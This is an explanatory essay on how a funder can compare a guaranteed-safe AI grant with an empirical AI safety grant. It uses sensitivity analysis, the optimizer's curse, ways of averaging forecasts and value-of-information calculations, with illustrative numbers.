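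## Testing how funding rankings change with the estimate

A funder rarely needs an exact probability. She needs to know which grant to make, and a wide range of probabilities may lead to the same choice. To find out how wide the range is, she can write the expected value of each grant per pound as

(p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …) / C

where each p is the chance that the grant produces some benefit, v is the value of that benefit and C is the cost. She then changes one input at a time and notes where the two grants swap places.

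This example uses invented numbers to compare two grants of £10 million each. The first funds an empirical project, perhaps on better tests for dangerous AI abilities, with a 50% chance of a benefit worth 2 units, so its expected value is 1. The second funds a guaranteed-safe AI project aimed at rung 4, where a verifier limits what frontier AI may do in some physical domains. This project has a probability p of producing a benefit worth 100 units, so its expected value is 100p. The two grants have equal expected value when p is 1%.

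Now suppose that the guaranteed-safe project also has a 60% chance of producing verified infrastructure worth 1, whether or not it reaches its main goal. The tie moves to

0.6 + 100p = 1, so p = 0.4%

If two advisers put p at 5% and 10%, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because the guaranteed-safe project ranks higher on either estimate (5.6 or 10.6 against 1). If they put it at 0.1% and 2%, the ranking depends on who is right, because the project is worth 0.7 on the lower estimate, which is less than the alternative, and 2.6 on the higher one, which is more.

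The other inputs move the tie too.

| Change to the example | Value of p at which the grants tie |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The empirical project has a 60% chance of success | 0.6% |
| The empirical project has a 40% chance of success | 0.2% |
| The infrastructure has a 30% chance of success | 0.7% |
| The infrastructure is worth 2 | No tie: the guaranteed-safe project always wins |
| The guaranteed-safe project costs twice as much | 1.4% |
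| Reaching rung 4 is worth 1,000 | 0.04% |
| Reaching rung 4 is worth 10 | 4% |

The value of success matters most here because people are so unsure of it. Dalrymple's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen by a factor of at least fourteen since 2022. If the value of success also fell by a factor of fourteen, the probability of success at which the funding options tie would rise from 0.4% to 5.6%. The advisers' estimates of 5% and 10% would then fall on opposite sides of the tie and lead to different rankings.

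Changing one input at a time can also make a ranking look more robust than it is. Halving the prize moves the tie to 0.8%, and halving the chance of infrastructure moves it to 0.7%, but halving both moves it to 1.4%.

### The difference the grant makes

In these calculations, p is how much the grant adds to the chance of success. Suppose a well-funded programme already has a 10% chance of reaching rung 4, and another £10 million would raise it to 10.3%. That 10% is 25 times the 0.4% needed to tie with the empirical project, but the grant adds only 0.3 percentage points, so the empirical project ranks higher. The same grant would be better spent on a programme with a 0.5% chance that would otherwise shut down, because it would add the full 0.5 points.

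The same goes for the side benefit. If AI companies would build three quarters of the verified infrastructure anyway, the grant adds 15 percentage points instead of 60, and the estimate at which the two projects tie rises to 0.85%. This seems a realistic worry, since Google DeepMind has already verified Signal's encryption. The empirical project needs the same adjustment, because somebody else might fund it.

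### Moving a real score by its margin of error

O'Brien and colleagues at least asked about extra money in their survey of research areas, so their ranking is a fair place to try the method on real numbers. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", the area closest to guaranteed-safe AI, came 45th of 76 with a score of 13.06 (3.92 for importance times 3.33 for tractability).

With 12 tractability ratings and a variance of 2.97, the standard error, a typical distance between the average of a sample and the average of everyone it represents, is

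√(2.97 / 12) = 0.50

The same formula gives a standard error of 0.47 for importance. If we move the area's averages by these amounts and keep every other area's averages the same, we get the following ranks.

| Change | Score | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.06 | 45 |
| Tractability up by one standard error | 15.0 | 28 |
| Tractability down by one standard error | 11.1 | 57 |
| Both averages up | 16.8 | 18 |
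| Both averages down | 9.8 | 64 |

Whether this matters depends on how many areas the funder supports. If she supports the top 30, an ordinary sampling error is enough to change whether this area gets any money. If she supports only the top ten, the area needs a score above 18. With its other scores unchanged, its tractability would have to rise above 4.6, which is two and a half standard errors above the estimate. We can therefore be much more confident that the area is outside the top ten than we can be of its exact rank.

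The calculation ignores errors in the other 75 scores, many of which rest on fewer ratings. It also ignores any bias in who chose to answer, and the scores aren't probabilities of success.

### Why the top choice tends to disappoint

Small samples also distort the ends of that ranking. Of the 76 areas, 29 had four or fewer ratings for importance, and those 29 fill six of the top ten places and seven of the bottom ten. Part of the pattern at the bottom may come from one group, since the last three areas are in the same category and had three raters each. But averages of three or four ratings vary widely in both directions, and some areas have probably reached the top by luck.

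*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone picks the option with the highest of several uncertain estimates, that estimate is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked. With three equally good options and a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If the true values are one standard error apart, picking the highest estimate selects the best option 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) attributes to a mistake in the simulation.

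The statistics post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the choice may still be good. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the funder should still pick the project with the highest one, but expect less from it than the estimate suggests. That project may be the wrong choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others, which is surely the case when she compares a guaranteed-safe project with an empirical one.

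In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects all came from the same distribution, with a spread of 100 lives per $1 million. The evaluator's errors had a spread of 50 lives for the "grounded" half of the charities and 200 for the "speculative" half. An evaluator who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives.

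Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess. If the prior guess is zero, the funder keeps this fraction of her estimate:

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

That gives 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. If we apply these factors to the two grants, the grants tie when 0.2 × (0.6 + 100p) = 0.8, or p = 3.4%. Applying 0.2 to the whole guaranteed-safe AI grant may be too harsh, because the estimate for verified infrastructure is probably about as reliable as the one for the empirical project. If the funder applies 0.2 only to the main prize and 0.8 to everything else, the grants tie at p = 1.6%. At an estimate of 2%, the guaranteed-safe AI grant therefore ranks first if she applies 0.8 to the side benefit, and second if she applies 0.2.

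An enthusiast could reasonably reply that the factor depends on the spread of the errors relative to the spread of the true values, not on the size of the errors alone. If the true values of speculative AI safety projects also vary four times as much as those of empirical ones, both kinds deserve a factor of 0.8 and they tie at 0.4% again. Nobody has measured either spread, and it is hard to see how anyone could when so few projects have finished.

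A funder should also avoid correcting for the same thing twice. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from one experiment, and titotal thinks a further correction would be a mistake. If the funder has already lowered p to allow for her own over-optimism, she has made at least part of this correction.

A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for a more extreme result, that the top-scoring option can predictably be the wrong one if reliability varies enough among the options. The reader gives the example of comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people.

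### Averaging 0.004% and 6.8%

For a funder who finds the invented sceptic and optimist equally credible, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is the 3.4% calculated earlier. The geometric mean is much lower:

√(0.00004 × 0.068) = 0.165%

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p). For probabilities this small, it gives 0.171%, almost the same as the geometric mean of the probabilities. The arithmetic mean is about 20 times as high as either. The two projects tie at 0.4%, which lies in between, so the funder would choose the guaranteed-safe project using the arithmetic mean and the empirical project using either geometric mean.

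This can happen with real answers too. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives an 18.7% risk of an AI catastrophe, which falls to about 1.6% if you take the geometric mean of thousands of forecasts assembled at random from the same survey answers.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean of probabilities. If one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds makes each event about 32.5% likely, for a total of about 97.5%.

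A single extreme answer can also dominate a geometric mean, so any panel member could veto a grant by giving a low enough probability. If the sceptic had said 0.000004%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.005%, but the arithmetic mean would still be 3.4%.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. In an example from the comments, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which makes the ticket look worth buying. Commenters also report that on the forecasting site Metaculus, medians and averages of log odds have consistently been more accurate than averages of probabilities. This is evidence against the arithmetic mean, but it comes from questions that many people answered and that were soon resolved. It may not apply to two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 1,700 on a question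 that might be settled in 2035.

The choice between a geometric and an arithmetic mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. A geometric mean makes sense if they have read the same evidence with different amounts of noise. But the optimist and the sceptic disagree about facts, such as whether an adequate world model is possible. One of them may be roughly right, which favours the arithmetic mean.

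It doesn't favour equal weights, though. The lottery example goes wrong because the tenth person deserves almost no weight. If the funder gives the optimist a weight w, the grants tie when

6.8% × w + 0.004% × (1 − w) = 0.4%

so w is about 6%. This is an easier number to think about than 0.4%. Someone who sees at least a 6% chance that the optimist is right should pick the guaranteed-safe project, at least before any correction for the optimizer's curse.

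### Whether to act on tiny probabilities

If the funder is sure that the sceptic is right, the main prize adds only 0.004 to the project's value. The project is then worth 0.604 in total, almost all of it from infrastructure. She could still reach the optimist's decision by supposing that success is worth 10,000 instead of 100, since a 0.004% chance of 10,000 is worth 0.4, exactly enough for a tie. Should she let a larger prize make up for such a small chance?

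Holden Karnofsky has made arguments that support both sides. A reader's comment on *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes his 2011 post for GiveWell, which opposed giving on the basis of an explicit formula full of guesses. He thought most people who tried to correct such formulas corrected them far too little, and he preferred strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more. In his 2016 essay on hits-based giving for Open Philanthropy, he warned against requiring strong evidence or a high chance of success, because that rule would have excluded some of philanthropy's greatest achievements. For instance, the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving about a billion lives.

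The two positions are compatible if "low" means something like 10%, the figure in the essay's example, but the sceptic's estimate is 2,500 times lower. Karnofsky also wanted funders to understand a field deeply and to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, so the essay gives little support for multiplying a guess by an enormous number.

The basic argument for acting on tiny probabilities is that rejecting them all can mean missing a likely success. If a thousand independent grants each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. But the argument works only if the grants are independent. A thousand grants for guaranteed-safe AI would all depend on whether people can model the physical world well enough, so most of them would succeed or fail together.

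Slow feedback is a more serious difficulty when success is very unlikely. After 29 failures in a row, a funder can be 95% confident that her success rate is below 10%, but she would need about 75,000 failures to be as confident that it is below 0.004%. A hits-based funder that expects 10% of its grants to succeed can find out within a decade or two if that estimate is too high. Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast the success of their grants and track the results. It publishes some failures, including pandemic-preparedness advocacy after which most of the proposed funding never arrived. It also lists successes, such as early support for David Baker, who later shared a Nobel Prize for protein design.

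Some critics doubt that even this is enough. The value of reducing existential risk may never be known, so *How many hits does hits-based giving get* suggests counting big foundations' past hits and misses and comparing them with those of government programmes that did similar work more cautiously. It would help if funders labelled their long shots in advance, so that nobody could apply the label only after a grant disappointed. *Feedback from where* argues against distributing money based on people's reputations rather than their records or concrete plans, and warns that such incentives may lead well-meaning people away from reality.

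Very small chances of harm also matter when the estimated chance of success is very low. Suppose there is a 0.004% chance that a faulty guarantee persuades a government to deploy a dangerous system, and that this would be as bad as success would be good. The funder can ignore this risk if the chance of success is 6.8%, as the optimist estimates, but it cancels the whole expected benefit if the chance is 0.004%, as the sceptic estimates. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to know whether harm or success is more likely.

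The same comment quotes Karnofsky's alternative to a single formula, which is to look at a decision from several perspectives and limit how much any uncertain one can count. An argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another would then get no more weight than an argument that it is ten times better. Another commenter objects that this limit disappears if the funder averages several models and then maximises expected value, because the model with the enormous prize still dominates the average. To keep the limit, the funder has to cap the prize or divide her budget before comparing grants. A Coefficient Giving commenter says the optimizer's curse is a problem there too and is one reason to divide money among several worldviews.

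Capping the assumed value of success seems sensible for guaranteed-safe AI. A funder who puts the probability of success at 5% can justify the grant without assuming an enormous payoff. At 0.004%, the funder should judge the project by the infrastructure it would produce, and would probably get more by funding that infrastructure directly.

### When a cheap test beats a better guess

A funder near the tie can argue about p or pay for an experiment. The value of the experiment is how much it improves her decision. Suppose that either the optimist or the sceptic is entirely right, and that a perfect test would reveal which. The empirical project produces a benefit of 1 for £10 million, so we can convert the test's value into pounds at that rate.

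| Chance that the optimist is right | Choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Empirical | £0.6 million |
| 6% | Guaranteed-safe, barely | £3.7 million |
| 50% | Guaranteed-safe | £2.0 million |
| 95% | Guaranteed-safe | £0.2 million |

The test is worth most to the funder who rates the two projects most nearly equal. In the second row, the guaranteed-safe project is worth 1.01 without a test. With a test, the funder has a 6% chance of learning that the project is worth 7.4, and otherwise she switches to the empirical project, which is worth 1. The average is 1.38, an improvement of 0.37.

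Real tests are less reliable. Suppose a team tries to build a certified world model of one small substation, and has a 60% chance of succeeding if the optimist is right and a 5% chance if the sceptic is. For the funder who gives the optimist a 6% chance of being right, success would raise that figure to 43%, and failure would lower it to 2.6%, which is low enough to make her switch. The test is still worth £2 million to her. It is worth nothing to a funder who starts at 50%, because even after a failure she would give the optimist a 30% chance and choose the guaranteed-safe project.

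A committed sceptic shouldn't pay for it either, because even if he accepted the optimist's number for the world model alone, his probability of success would be only a tenth of what he needs. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends spending much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and looking for the questions that best separate the two. For guaranteed-safe AI, that means testing the world model and the specification together where possible, and not paying for more evidence that AI can write proofs.

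Refining the estimate is more useful than funding an experiment when people disagree because they have different events in mind, as Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro did over DNA synthesis. An afternoon's conversation can clear that up. Once everyone means the same event, asking for more opinions mostly repeats evidence the funder already has, while an experiment produces new evidence. Even a small grant can do this. Open Philanthropy calls it "giving to learn", having found that the opportunities it hears about depend heavily on whether it has shown a willingness to pay.

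Waiting for the result also lowers the value of the substation test. If the test takes a year, and the delay cuts the guaranteed-safe project's chance of success by a fifth, the test's value to the funder at 6% falls from £2 million to about £1.5 million. She should still run it if it costs £500,000, but not if it costs £1.8 million.
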